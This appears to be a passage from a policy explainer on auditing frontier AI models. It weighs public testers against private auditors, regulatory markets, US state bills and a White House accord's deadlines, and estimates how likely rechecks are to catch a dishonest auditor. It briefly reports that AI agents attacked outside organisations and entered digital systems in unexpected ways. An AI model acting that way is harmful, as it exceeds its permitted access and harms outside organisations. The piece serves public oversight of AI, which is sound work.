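A government that copied existing arrangements from other industries could also copy their mistakes. Credit ratings scored low on criticality, yet inflated ratings of mortgage securities contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. In aviation, where public involvement is among the highest, the American regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

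The recommendation also depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven conditions: the four measures of criticality plus public attention, market concentration and the rarity of the skills needed. Company accounts averaged 1.43, aircraft safety 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. By this logic, people who expect AI to score near the bottom of that range have little reason to build a large public inspectorate.

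### A biological test, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The potential harm to outsiders is severe, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Testing takes specialists a long time, and a leaked transcript could itself help an attacker. All four measures point to a public body or experts it appoints.

If six developers each released three major models a year, auditors would have 18 launches to cover. Collecting the evidence for each launch would take 10 to 100 people one month, or 15 to 150 full-time staff over the year. Judging the test results would take another 3 to 20 people one month per launch, or about 5 to 30 full-time staff. A government could plausibly build a team of that size to judge the results, though it would need more people if several companies launched in the same month.

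Some of the work can be done outside government. Outside virologists and a private company could help develop the questions, much as Scale AI did for the US centre's chemistry benchmark. They could first test the questions on models with public weights, which would not require access to any developer's secrets. Government staff with security clearance would then collect the evidence on the unreleased model, using a version that refuses fewer requests, with help from the developer's engineers.

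The public body would judge the evidence itself, because the developer has money at stake and a private firm might want more of the developer's business. Its judgement would not block the release unless a law made it binding. Stein and colleagues recommend that developers at least commit, before a test, to what they will do at each level of result.

For the same launch, a private firm could check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Its auditors would read the risk assessments, interview the managers who approved the release and look for missing signatures. They could do this without seeing any dangerous answers. A public body could then review a sample of the firm's work.

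Britain already has something like this division and the United States has the beginnings of one, but neither has a law giving the public tester the access that Stein and colleagues consider necessary.

### Regulatory markets and the state bills

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in their 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets", in which private organisations would do much of the regulating as well as the auditing. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

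The private regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways to meet the government's goals. They could also pay salaries that a public agency cannot match and revise their methods without waiting for a legislature. The government would supervise a few regulators instead of every company and take away the licence of any regulator that failed.

Regulatory markets work only if the government can tell whether a private regulator is meeting its goals. In Gujarat, the state could send someone to measure the smoke again. For frontier models, officials would need their own testers to find out, before anyone was hurt, that a private regulator had approved something dangerous. Regulatory markets could therefore reduce the number of public testers but would not remove the need for them.

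Several American bills use parts of this idea, including the federal FRONTIER Act. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them than if certification brought only good publicity.

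California's AB 1405 focuses on auditors. Its 2025 version would have made them enrol with the state and allowed people to report their misconduct. Such a register would help a regulator find bad auditors, although certification did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Another state measure, Illinois's SB 315, deals with outside audits of frontier developers.

For any of these measures, the experience in Gujarat suggests looking first at who selects the auditor, who pays and whether anyone repeats the work, because a law can require annual audits and still leave all three to the developer.

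### The White House accord and its deadlines

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 uses private auditors without a public licensing system. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates for putting it into practice. CNA (2026) reported these milestones from the White House's statement:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
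| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord sets dates, which makes it easier to check than most voluntary promises. By early January, outsiders should be able to see which companies have announced a process for their controls, and they can ask each company to name its auditor. The accord also focuses on models that enter other systems, which is a real problem because AI agents attacked outside organisations during the summer.

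The order of the dates is less reassuring, because a company can hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist. The two may therefore agree on the terms of the audit before they know what it should measure. The auditor could use that month to help write demanding standards, but it would then have to judge controls it had helped design, a familiar conflict of interest in accounting.

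The milestones CNA lists don't cover who must approve an auditor, whether anyone will check its work or what the public will see. If companies make those choices themselves, the accord will have the same basic weakness as Gujarat's old system. It will also lack a regulator with the power to punish a company for a bad report.

### Will companies choose lenient auditors?

The main objection to private auditors is that a developer will hire the one most likely to approve its model. Even without bribery, auditors who find too many problems can lose work to competitors who find fewer, and over time the auditors still in business may be those who ask the easiest questions.

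There is also some evidence for this outside Gujarat, in finance. Duflo and colleagues describe research that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies being rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

AI auditors would have reasons to resist, including professional pride and fear for their reputation. But reputation protects the public only if people can tell a good audit from a bad one. When both the test and the result are confidential, as they often are for dangerous capabilities, a careless auditor may keep a good reputation for years.

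If a public body assigned auditors at random, developers could not choose their own. Paying auditors from a central fund would also stop a developer from controlling their income, even if the money came from the industry. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. If the fees were compulsory, a developer could not withhold them to punish an auditor for an unfavorable report.

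Removing developers' payments is not enough to make auditors independent. OpenAI did not pay METR for its 2026 inquiry, but OpenAI still chose the investigators and could redact their report. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, because they do consulting work as well. Banning auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit would deal with that problem.

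Time limits are a weaker protection. They can stop an auditor from becoming too close to one client, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when false reports were common. An auditor still has a reason to be lenient with its current client if it knows that every future client will look at its record.

Backchecks would probably add the most, and in one way they are easier for AI than for factories. A second team can run the same test on the same saved version of a model, but it can't measure the smoke a factory emitted during last week's visit. Test results vary between runs, so the second team would need enough runs to tell a bad audit from random variation.

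The small number of AI audits makes a dishonest auditor harder to catch. Suppose an auditor falsifies every report and a public body has a 20% chance of rechecking each one. The chance of catching the auditor at least once in ten audits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An AI auditor might do only three audits a year, which would reduce the chance to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. To restore it to 89%, the public body would have to recheck more than half of the audits.

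The Federation of American Scientists wants to involve federally funded research centres in the government's classified cyber tests. The centres include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and a national-security centre run by MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they could not easily seek contracts from the developers they assessed. They also already have secure buildings and experienced staff.

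Under the federation's plan, federal agencies would make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud-computing services. The same centres could recheck private audits of frontier models. They would be funded by the government rather than by developers, so they would be better placed to expose a lenient auditor than to contradict an administration that wanted a model released.
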